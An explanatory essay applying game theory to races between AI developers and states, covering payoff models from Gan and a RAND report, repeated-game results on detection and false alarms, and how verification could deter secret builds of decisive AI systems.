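# Can AI development races be cooperative when defection is hard to detect?

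## What is the dilemma, and why does secrecy make it worse?

An AI race is a contest between companies, or between states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The contestants may all think the pace is dangerous and still keep it up, because each expects to lose by slowing down alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, calls this a collective action problem, because every actor has a reason to hurry even though hurrying may raise the chance of catastrophe for all of them. They could agree to slow down together, but one party might keep building in secret, and if it finishes first, the others may have no way left to respond.

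The racers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. ASI is AI far beyond human ability.

### Who races, and what pacing means

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. In June 2026 he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two governments. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is far less than an arms control agreement.

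In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed pacing, in which developers slow the rate at which they improve their models. Under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), companies would continue training and making technical progress, but take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. A company that races moves to the next model as fast as its chips and staff allow and does less work on alignment and safeguards.

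Proposals for agreements between states go further. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pact under which two countries stop all research into stronger AI and continue only safety research. Gan has in mind Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

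From here on, to pace means holding development at an agreed or safe speed, or pausing it entirely. To race means developing as fast as possible and giving up some safety work. A secret build is racing while appearing to pace, and a breakout is a secret build that gets far enough to be decisive before the others can respond.

### The four payoffs

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the situation to a small table. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Each entry is one player's payoff, and the other player faces the same table.

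| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This player paces** | R = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **This player races** | T = 3.2 | P = 1.0 |

The numbers are Gan's, but the letters are the ones textbooks use (Gan writes C for mutual pacing and R for mutual racing). The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Gan assumes that a country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4, and concedes that no evidence guides either figure. If both countries pace or both race, they split the control evenly. A catastrophe would wipe out everything, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pace, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pacing subtracts 0.2.

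If both countries pace, each gets a payoff of 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one races, it takes all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the other gets only the value of survival, minus the cost of pacing, for 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Compared with mutual pacing, racing alone doubles the risk of catastrophe for both countries but still gives the racer a higher payoff.

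With payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a player 0.7 more than pacing if the other side paces and 0.4 more if the other side races, so it is better whatever the player believes its rival will do. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to race, which gives each player 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paced.

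A stag hunt differs only in that R is larger than T. If T falls from 3.2 to 2.0, for example, and the other payoffs stay the same, each player prefers to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. Both players prefer the first, but each has to trust the other to pace.

The theoretical sections that follow use the four numbers in the table first as payoffs per round, when the same players repeat the game, and then as payoffs for a single episode, which is how Gan uses them.

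### What secrecy adds

Secrecy changes nothing in the payoff table alone, because the players already choose without seeing each other's move, and both race. It matters because most ways out of a prisoner's dilemma let one player's move depend on what the other has done. If one country starts to race in the open, and its rival sees this and starts racing too, early enough to matter, the first country ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. It would have done better to pace and keep its 2.5. Penalties for breaking a treaty and threats to stop cooperating next year work the same way, and all of these require someone to notice the defection. A country that can build unnoticed could again get 3.2.

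Secrecy also hurts players who do not want to cheat, because they cannot easily show that they are pacing. This is the main problem in a stag hunt. With T at 2.0, a player does best to pace only if it believes the chance that the other is racing is below about 56 per cent. Above that, it does better to race, so suspicion can start a race even when both sides would have kept the agreement.

### The sceptical case

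The best-known argument that no agreement could survive this dilemma is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand that economic and military supremacy depends on it, and that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. The belief that would lead them to negotiate would therefore also tempt them to cheat. He concludes that "breakout" is "too easy" because the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will do so are both too great.

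Aschenbrenner supports this with a comparison to nuclear arms control. The arms reductions of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a crash programme to build more would not have overturned the balance. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few would dominate. He thinks an AI agreement would be similarly unstable. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that broke the treaty with a hidden crash programme could pull far ahead of the others.

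The argument depends heavily on whether a small lead would be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, and he compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. He expects that superintelligent researchers could pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had. He thinks even a lead of months could plausibly be enough. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the institute IAPS, describes how a small lead might grow. The group that first automates AI research gets better AI, which speeds up its research again. Aschenbrenner adds that the leader could probably locate and disable a rival's nuclear forces. If he is right, the rival could not fall back on its existing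 weapons either.

Hunter Ash reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by another route. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with him, quotes his post at length. Ash describes himself as about as far from an "AI safetyist" as one can be, but he uses safety advocates' own view of AI to argue that nuclear deterrence is the wrong model for it. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them. The threat of retaliation deters it from striking first, and it can safely wait because it could retaliate too. With AGI, on that view, building it and "firing" it "are the same action", so a country that refrains from building it gives up its means of retaliation. If its rival secretly builds AGI that does what its makers want, the contest is over: "You can't suddenly build your own in retaliation".

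The essay's payoffs for a nuclear standoff help show what Ash thinks is missing from an AI race. If both sides refrain, each gets 0. A side that strikes first suffers retaliation and gets −2. If both strike, each gets −4, and a side that refrains while the other strikes gets −5. Retaliation makes this a stag hunt by pushing the payoff for striking first below the payoff for peace. After both superpowers had built the bomb, they still had this second, safer game to play. There is no second game if building a technology and using it are the same act.

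Ash concedes that his argument fails for anyone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity "well north of 50%", since winning the race would then be worth little. The essay's author replies that a far smaller risk is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt.

### Three conditions in one argument

Aschenbrenner and Ash run together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The system is built only once, and whoever completes it decides the race, so there is no later round in which to punish defection. Both writers rely mainly on this argument. If leads stayed narrow, or if a breakout shifted the balance without ending the race, ordinary retaliation would matter again.

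The claim that a decisive AI system can be built in secret depends on how much a large project's buildings, power supply, chips and staff reveal when its owners try to hide it. If everyone could see the system coming, the problem would be different, because others could act before it was finished.

A further claim is that others cannot check whether a party is complying. This goes beyond the claim about secrecy, because inspectors with a right of entry might find a project that escapes notice from outside. The two sceptics argue for this claim the least. Aschenbrenner does not discuss inspection in the chapter, and Ash says that compliance would be "near-impossible to enforce" but leaves the reasons for another post.

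### What exactly is hidden

"Secret" can mean different things. A state might hide that a project exists, using unreported chips in a building nobody has identified. Aschenbrenner's crash programme is an example of this.

More often, the project's existence is public knowledge and its progress is uncertain. A rival government knows that the leading AI companies exist, but it may not know how capable their unreleased models are. In Gan's model, too, each country knows that the other has a programme. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes research during the pause and passes the level at which the other stopped.

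How careful a project is may also be the hardest thing to judge from outside. Gan points out that a developer uses its chips for serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research, and that time spent on one is lost to the others. In his model, a company at full speed gives half its computing power to research into stronger models and 5 per cent to safety. It could cut the safety share to 2 per cent without buying a chip or changing its electricity bill. Abraham and colleagues similarly define an accelerated strategy as a faster approach that gives risk mitigation a lower priority.

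Each of these secrets calls for a different kind of check. Plan A has inspectors count chips and audit data centres, which gives evidence of whether an unreported project exists. It also confines training runs to audited sites and opens research to view, which gives evidence of progress. To check carefulness, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in some banks. These evaluators could report that a known laboratory had been careless, but they would not help detect a laboratory that nobody had told them about.

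### The answers on offer

Aschenbrenner thinks cooperation is impossible only while the race is close. He proposes that a US-led alliance build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once China can see that it will lose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with an equally bleak result from a formal model. When the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

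Others think cooperation is possible because the danger is shared. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a "trust dilemma", similar to the stag hunt, and argue that the assumptions which make a state want to win also make the race too dangerous to run. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish actor. In *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), a summary of their game-theory paper, Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leave open whether those conditions hold today.

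A third group thinks cooperation depends on verification, meaning monitoring to show whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Gan is in this group because in his model a pact can hold if enough monitoring to deter a secret build costs neither country more than it gains from the pact. Amodei has moved towards this position. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. On 7 December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his other objection, that a pause gives up great benefits.

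The remaining answer is that rivals will hold back only under threat. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses the main proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would watch for one another's attempts to build superintelligence and deter them with measures such as cyberattacks on data centres. This approach requires neither trust nor a later round in which to punish defectors, but it still depends on detection, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found.

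## How does repetition sustain cooperation when moves are only partly visible?

Both players race in the one-shot game, but if they play repeatedly, a player that races now may be worse off later as a result. In his MIT lectures *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) names three requirements for repetition to change the result: players must be patient, have enough information about one another's moves, and be willing to carry out the punishments they threaten.

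### How much the future must count

Suppose two rivals play the game with the four payoffs once per round, where a round might be a year or one generation of models. The discount factor, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by d², and so on, so 2.5 in every round forever is worth 2.5/(1 − d), or 25 if d is 0.9. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the probability that there will be another round. If it represents that probability, a d of 0.9 means the race lasts ten rounds on average.

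The simplest strategy that makes use of the future is grim trigger: pace until a defection is seen, then race for ever. Assume for now that each player sees the other's move at the end of every round. A player that keeps pacing gets R each time. A player that races gets T once and P in every round after that. Pacing is at least as good if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

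With the numbers in the running example, the threshold for d is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. At a d of 0.9, racing is worth 3.2 + 9 = 12.2, while pacing is worth 25. The threat is also credible, because once both sides are racing, neither gains by being the only one to pace.

If every move is visible, punishment does not have to last forever. A single round of mutual racing reduces the defector's payoff by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, nearly twice the 0.7 it gained by defecting.

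### The folk theorem and the last round

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a much more general result. Two players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of moves could produce, provided each player gets more than the other can hold it down to. In the AI race, a player can always secure 1.0 by racing, so any feasible pair of payoffs above 1.0 for both players qualifies.

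The folk theorem therefore allows a wide range of outcomes, including mutual pacing and an unequal pact in which one country races in every fifth round while the other always paces. Under that pact, the privileged country averages about 2.64 and the other about 2.12, which is still more than 1.0. Racing for ever is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that patient rivals could cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

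It also requires that another round always be possible. Suppose both players know that round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both race. In round nine they can foresee this, and they know that racing now can't make round ten any worse, so they race in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, defection in every round is then the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A pause with a published end date could have this problem if the parties had no later dealings that cheating could damage.

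Small changes in the assumptions can stop the unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that people seem to cooperate in long games with a known end, and they discuss an explanation other economists had proposed a few years earlier. If there is a small chance that the other player is the type to cooperate until betrayed, even a purely selfish player gains by protecting its reputation. They then show that almost any outcome of the endless game can also occur in a long finite one, depending on what kind of irrationality the players suspect. The unravelling also requires a one-shot game with only one equilibrium. In the stag hunt version of the race, where T is 2.0, both players can pace in the last round because neither wants to race against a pacer.

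### When a defection may escape notice

Now suppose that a player's racing comes to light with probability q in each round, and otherwise stays hidden for good. Racing for one round gains T − R. With probability q it also costs the difference between pacing and racing in every later round, which is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation if

d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R).

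At a d of 0.9, a detection chance of 5.2 per cent per round is enough to sustain cooperation. The figure is this low because a racer gains 0.7 but puts 13.5 at risk, about 19 times as much. A player that plans to keep racing does no better, because it has to escape detection in every round. At 5.2 per cent a round, it has about a 59 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten rounds and about a 34 per cent chance for 20.

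The required chance rises quickly as the race gets shorter.

| Average number of rounds | Discount factor | Detection chance needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 46.7% |

Below a discount factor of 0.32, even certain detection fails to deter.

A country may be unable to tell from its own payoff that a rival has cheated, even though cheating lowers that payoff from 2.5 to 0.6 on average. Wolitzky treats the entries in such a payoff table as averages. What a player actually receives in a round depends only on its own move and the signal it sees, so the payoff adds no information beyond these. Gan's numbers can be read this way because they average over whether a catastrophe happens. A country that paced and survived would not learn from its survival alone what the other had done.

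### False alarms

So far, an alarm has always meant that somebody cheated. In practice, alarms can be false. An unexplained data centre, for example, may turn out to serve customers. Suppose that 2 per cent of honest rounds produce an alarm, and that any alarm leads to permanent racing. With d at 0.9, the value of cooperating falls from 25 to about 22.7. The detection chance needed to deter cheating rises from 5.2 to about 8.1 per cent, because honest players now risk punishment too and have a less valuable future to lose.

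More patience makes grim trigger perform worse here. A false alarm occurs once in 50 rounds on average, so the two sides eventually start racing and never stop, and patient players give more weight to those later rounds. The average payoff per round falls from 2.27 when d is 0.9 to 1.50 when d is 0.99 and 1.07 when d is 0.999, which is barely better than never having cooperated.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a more forgiving arrangement for a cartel. Firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but each could secretly sell more than its share. They can see only the market price, not one another's output, and a low price may mean either that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time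 and then resume the cartel.

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, so every firm can work out that the low price came from weak demand, but they have to fight the price war anyway. If they excused one another whenever they believed that nobody had cheated, each firm could overproduce without risking a price war, and would start to. Green and Porter give an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In a week when no firm cheats, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that a price war starts. Each war lasts ten weeks, and the industry has about one a year. In this model price wars hold the cartel together, although economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing.

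The same approach works in the running example. Suppose honest rounds set off a false alarm 2 per cent of the time and racing sets off an alarm 20 per cent of the time. With a d of 0.9, four rounds of mutual racing after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, but three are slightly too few. Cooperation is worth about 24.1 with the four-round punishment and 22.7 under grim trigger.

The comparison with AI is weakest when punishment is triggered by mistake, because a price war does relatively little harm. If Gan's 40 per cent risk of catastrophe under mutual racing applied afresh in each round, the two countries would have about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a four-round punishment. Even if they survived, they could not easily return to where they were, since each would keep what it had learned while racing.

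### When everyone sees the same evidence

The cartel's price is a public signal because everyone sees the same price. This helps because players know when the others will start and stop punishing. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed the standard way to analyse such games. Their method splits the value of an agreement into today's payoff and a promised future value that depends on today's signal. Each promised value must itself be the value of some equilibrium. They gave a procedure for computing all the values that meet this test, and proved that the set of achievable average payoffs does not shrink as players become more patient.

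Patience does not remove the cost of errors, however. If both players must always receive the same treatment, the most they can average per round is, after putting the running letters into Wolitzky's formula,

R − f(T − R)/(q − f),

where f is the chance of an alarm in an honest round and q the chance when one side races. With 2 and 20 per cent, the result is 2.42. If racing raises the chance of an alarm only to 5 per cent, it is 2.03. The discount factor does not appear in the formula. It must be high enough for the threat to work, but beyond that only better evidence helps.

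The loss arises because a general alarm does not identify a culprit, so any response must hurt everybody. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that the folk theorem returns if the signals let players statistically distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Players can then transfer value from the suspect to the other player instead of destroying it. In a version that Wolitzky describes, each player has its own noisy indicator and pays the other a fine when that indicator looks bad. With the 2 and 20 per cent rates, a fine of 3.9 would cancel the gain from racing. Honest countries would sometimes pay the fine, but they would receive it just as often, so each would still average the full 2.5. Evidence that points to a particular country is therefore more valuable than equally reliable evidence that some country is building.

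Cooperation also depends on whether the signal brings good or bad news. Wolitzky presents a result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce for players who can change course very often, so that most rounds bring no news. The players can cooperate by punishing bad news that cheating makes more frequent, such as a leak from a secret laboratory. But if the news is good and honest effort makes it more frequent, cooperation that treats all players equally fails however patient they are, because they would have to punish the absence of news, which is nearly as common when players are honest as when they cheat.

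### When each side has only its own evidence

Rival governments often rely on intelligence they do not share, a situation economists call private monitoring. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributed the mathematical difficulty of such games to the lack of common information, and wrote that little had been known about them until a few years earlier.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses a two-round example to show how cooperation can break down. In terms of the race, two governments have agreed to pace, and each is sure that the other is doing so. If one then receives a report that its rival is racing, it assumes the report is wrong. If the two sides' errors are independent, it also has no reason to think that the rival has received a bad report, so the rival will probably keep cooperating. Retaliation would wreck an agreement that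 is still intact, so the government ignores the report. But the rival can foresee this, and so has no reason to pace in the first place. Wolitzky proves that if each player has a single best reply to what it expects, no agreement of this form survives, even if the reports are almost never wrong.

Grim trigger fails here only when the two governments' errors are independent. If both nearly always receive the same report, each can expect the other to react to it too, and the strategy works. This is an argument for joint inspections whose findings go to both sides, even if national intelligence services are just as accurate.

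Uncertainty about the rival offers another solution, because a government that thinks the other might really be racing has reason to take a report seriously. In one family of solutions, called belief-free equilibria, each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between pacing and racing, and neither needs to guess what the other has seen. With the running numbers, a d of 0.9 and nearly perfect signals, a pacing player that sees its rival race would start racing about 5.2 per cent of the time. A racing player that sees its rival pace would go back to pacing about 3 per cent of the time. The 5.2 per cent is the same threshold as before, since a defector faces the same risk whether its rival rarely notices or rarely reacts.

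It is hard to picture governments behaving like this. Wolitzky points out that an indifferent player has no reason to randomise in the required way, and that a slight preference for one move could determine its choice instead. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) found that a few participants with fixed habits are enough to break such equilibria in a different setting, where players meet new partners each round.

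The theorems for private monitoring are remarkably strong as pure existence results. Matsushima's *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring* (2001) proved a folk theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals and almost no requirement on their accuracy. Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) extended the result to nearly all two-player games, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. The players do not need to communicate. If they can, Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) requires less of the signals. Roughly, each player's possible moves must produce statistically different signals.

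### Why a short race is different

All of these theorems take the quality of the signals as fixed and concern whether players can cooperate when their discount factor is close enough to 1. Very patient players can cooperate despite poor signals because they can pool evidence over many rounds before deciding whether to punish, and because a small change in their prospects over a very long future can outweigh a gain today. Players in a race that lasts only a handful of rounds have neither advantage.

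Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measured how patience trades off against the quality of monitoring. In any equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private, a player's average gain from deviating can be no larger than

√[d/(1 − d) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the odds of each signal. Payoff variance, the variation in a player's payoff over the course of the game, limits how much that player can be rewarded or punished. If the bound is smaller than what a player would gain by racing, no strategy can sustain the agreement. The factor d/(1 − d) is 9 for a race that lasts ten rounds on average and 1 for a race that lasts two. With the same payoff variance, detectability would have to be nine times as high in the shorter race to give the same bound.

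In the standard model, every round also starts from the same payoffs, so a country that raced unnoticed last year has no head start this year, and its rival can still punish it at full strength next year. In an actual AI race, a lead may build on itself, and after a breakout the rival may have no later round in which to punish.

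## What changes when the build happens once and ends the game?

In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a player that races for one round gains 0.7 and risks losing 13.5 from later cooperation. But it loses the 13.5 only if the others can still hurt it in later rounds, and they cannot if it completes a decisive system in the round it cheats.

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares the AGI race with overfishing, which also starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Fleets fish year after year, so they can punish one another for cheating, and they gain less from cheating as fish run out. Neither condition holds for AGI in the most pessimistic models, where the first developer to finish locks in its lead.

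Caring more about the future may even make conflict more likely. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) studies disputes such as wars and lawsuits, where the winner of a fight gains a lasting advantage. The two sides can settle in each period, but they cannot sign a long-term contract to disarm, so they keep paying for arms or lawyers. A fight is costly and risky, but the winner saves those expenses in every later period, and a loser who has been eliminated cannot retaliate. Fighting therefore becomes more attractive as the two sides value the future more, whereas the usual lesson of repeated games is that valuing the future supports cooperation. In the paper's laboratory experiment, participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue.

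*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) describes the same trade-off between countries. War locks in the winner's gains and ends the cost of arming, whereas the parties to a settlement must keep renegotiating it under the threat of war. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), states can limit their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI development makes a decisive win more tempting if the pause is expensive to maintain or needs constant renegotiation.

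### An end that nobody can date

The race may have only one finish, but the rivals make many choices before it, and whether those choices leave room for cooperation depends on what the rivals know about the date. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) contrasts two kinds of uncertainty about when a game ends. If the game will end at an uncertain time before a fixed date, the longest it could still run shrinks towards zero, so cooperation unravels backwards just as it does when everyone knows the last round. If the game instead has the same chance of ending in every round, players who reach round 50 can expect as many further rounds as they could in round 1, so punishment is still a threat. The chance of ending can vary, provided it never becomes too large.

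Two governments that see a 10 per cent chance of AGI each year are in the second situation. If they become convinced that it will arrive by 2045, they move into the first, even though 2045 is further away than the ten years they previously expected to wait.

However, nobody gains when Rasmusen's game ends. AGI would bring a prize, and racing improves a country's chance of winning it.

### The RAND model

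Abraham and colleagues include that prize in their model. They begin with a race that the countries run once, and assume that exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both pace or both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, the pacer's chance falls to x, below one half, and the racer's rises to 1 − x. If either country races, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers. They lose c even if the pacer finishes first, and the loss is no larger when both race.

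A country that races alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, the game becomes a stag hunt. Suppose, for illustration, that A exceeds B by 8, x is 0.2 and c is 1. Racing alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Subtracting c leaves the country 1.4 better off than if it had paced, so both countries race.

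In the longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Meanwhile, they collect returns from ordinary progress in AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | Advantage of finishing first over finishing second | 8 |
| x | Chance that a country pacing against a racer finishes first | 0.2 |
| c | Shared cost if AGI arrives while anyone is racing | 1 |
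| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round | 0.5 or 0.9 |
| C | Interim return per round to each country if both pace | 1 |
| D | Interim return per round to each country if both race | 0.5 |
| F | Interim return per round to a country racing alone | 1.5 |

Suppose both countries play grim trigger. After simplification, the condition for pacing to hold is

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

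The left side is what a defector loses. The defector is certain to incur the shared cost, because everyone races from then on until AGI arrives. It also gives up the better interim return from mutual pacing, over an average of p/(1 − p) rounds of waiting. The right side is what the defector gains. Its head start matters only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats, which has probability 1 − p. If AGI does not arrive, the defector has earned F instead of D for one round.

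When p is 0.5, AGI arrives after two rounds on average. The left side is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the right side is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, so cooperation fails. When p is 0.9, the average wait is ten rounds. The left side rises to 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the right side falls to 0.24 + 0.9 = 1.14, so cooperation holds easily. Cooperation begins to hold when p is about 0.55, which is an average wait of a little over two rounds.

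A long wait sustains cooperation at a p of 0.9 only because each country can retaliate if the other races. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which each country fixes its strategy once for the whole race. With these numbers, a country would then do better by racing alone at every value of p, because it would earn more both during the wait and at the end.

It also depends on C being larger than D, meaning that the rivals do better in the meantime if they pace together than if they race together. This could be wrong, because racing is expensive but may also bring profitable products to market sooner. If D were 1.2 instead of 0.5, cooperation would fail at a p of 0.9, and a longer wait would make it even harder to sustain.

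The model also keeps p fixed, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as research accumulates. Suppose both countries know that p will drop from 0.9 to 0.5 on a certain date. Pacing would break down on that date whatever they had done before, so the threat of ending cooperation would deter nobody in the preceding round. Cooperation would then fail in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one.

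Two other assumptions matter more for secret builds. The first is that every move is visible, so a defector has only one round before its rival responds. The second is that racing changes who finishes first but not when, since p is the same whether the countries pace or race. In practice, a secret builder might race for many rounds before anyone noticed, and its work would bring the finish closer.

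### A secret build that may finish

Adding a finish to the running example shows the effect of dropping both assumptions. This version is an illustration, not a published model. The discount factor is 0.9, so lasting cooperation is worth 25 and lasting racing 10. In each round, a secret builder has a chance h of completing a decisive system. Victory is worth 40 in total from the next round on, equivalent to 4 per round for ever. If the builder does not finish, the others notice the build with probability q and race for ever after. If it finishes in a round in which they would have noticed, it still wins. For simplicity, nobody wins decisively when both sides race openly.

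A country that builds secretly for one round gets 3.2 straight away. From the next round on, it can expect 40 with probability h and 10 with probability (1 − h)q. Otherwise nobody has noticed, and it can go back to pacing, which is worth 25. Pacing throughout is at least as good if

25 ≥ 3.2 + 0.9 × [40h + (1 − h)(10q + 25(1 − q))].

Subtracting 3.2 from both sides and dividing by 0.9 leaves 24.22 on the left. The expression in square brackets is equal to 25 + 15h − 15(1 − h)q, so the condition becomes

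(1 − h)q ≥ h + 0.052.

The left side is the chance that the others catch an unfinished build in a given round. That chance must exceed the chance of finishing by about five percentage points to deter the builder. The rule is this simple because 25 is halfway between 10 and 40, so a builder loses as much by being caught as it gains by winning. The threshold is the same for a country that plans to keep building until it finishes or is caught.

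| Chance of finishing per round (h) | Average rounds to finish if nobody notices | Detection chance needed per round (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never finishes | 5% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Above about 0.47 | About 2 or fewer | No chance is high enough |

The first row is the threshold from the ordinary repeated game, where very patient players need almost no chance of detection. Patience helps much less when the build happens once and ends the game. If the payoffs per round stay the same and the discount factor approaches 1, the 0.052 shrinks to zero but h remains. Even endlessly patient rivals would need a 33 per cent chance of detection per round to deter a build with an h of 0.25.

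Deterrence requires much less detection when the others can react sooner. Suppose a round lasts a year, and the builder has a 25 per cent chance of finishing within the year. If the others can notice and respond only once a year, they need a 40 per cent chance of detection to deter it. If they can do so every quarter, about 9 per cent per quarter is enough, or 31 per cent over the year. Reaction time matters more for fast builds. With yearly reactions, even certain detection fails to deter a build that has more than a 47 per cent chance of finishing within a year, but quarterly reactions raise that limit to 93 per cent.

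How long the build takes, compared with the time the others need to notice and respond, matters more than the fact that it happens only once. A one-time build that takes 20 rounds is not much harder to deter than ordinary cheating. One that takes two rounds is just as final, but it may be impossible to deter by threatening such a response.

The detection chance needed also depends on the value of winning. If victory were worth 30 instead of 40, it would fall from 40 to 18 per cent at an h of 0.25. If victory were worth 100, no detection chance would be enough once h exceeded about 0.16. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable that runs from nothing to winner-takes-all. In its one-shot model, the smaller the advantage, the less harmful a loss of control has to be for a mutual pause to become stable. Leonard Dung, a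 co-author, challenged the assumption of a decisive advantage in an earlier paper with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

### One build or many steps?

Developers approach AGI through a succession of models, many of which rivals can see. Rivals can respond to each visible model before the race is decided.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a race of this kind. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, or if they were falling behind. These results come from exploratory analysis, since the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses.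 They suggest that people respond to a rival's moves, as reciprocal pacing requires, but that a player who has fallen behind may race even if the rival is now being careful.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, proposed turning a single exchange into a series of smaller ones. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and the fear of this may prevent any agreement. If they split their donations into small payments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one payment at a time. A pact on AI could work similarly, with each side accepting a slightly stricter limit after confirming that the other had kept to the last one.

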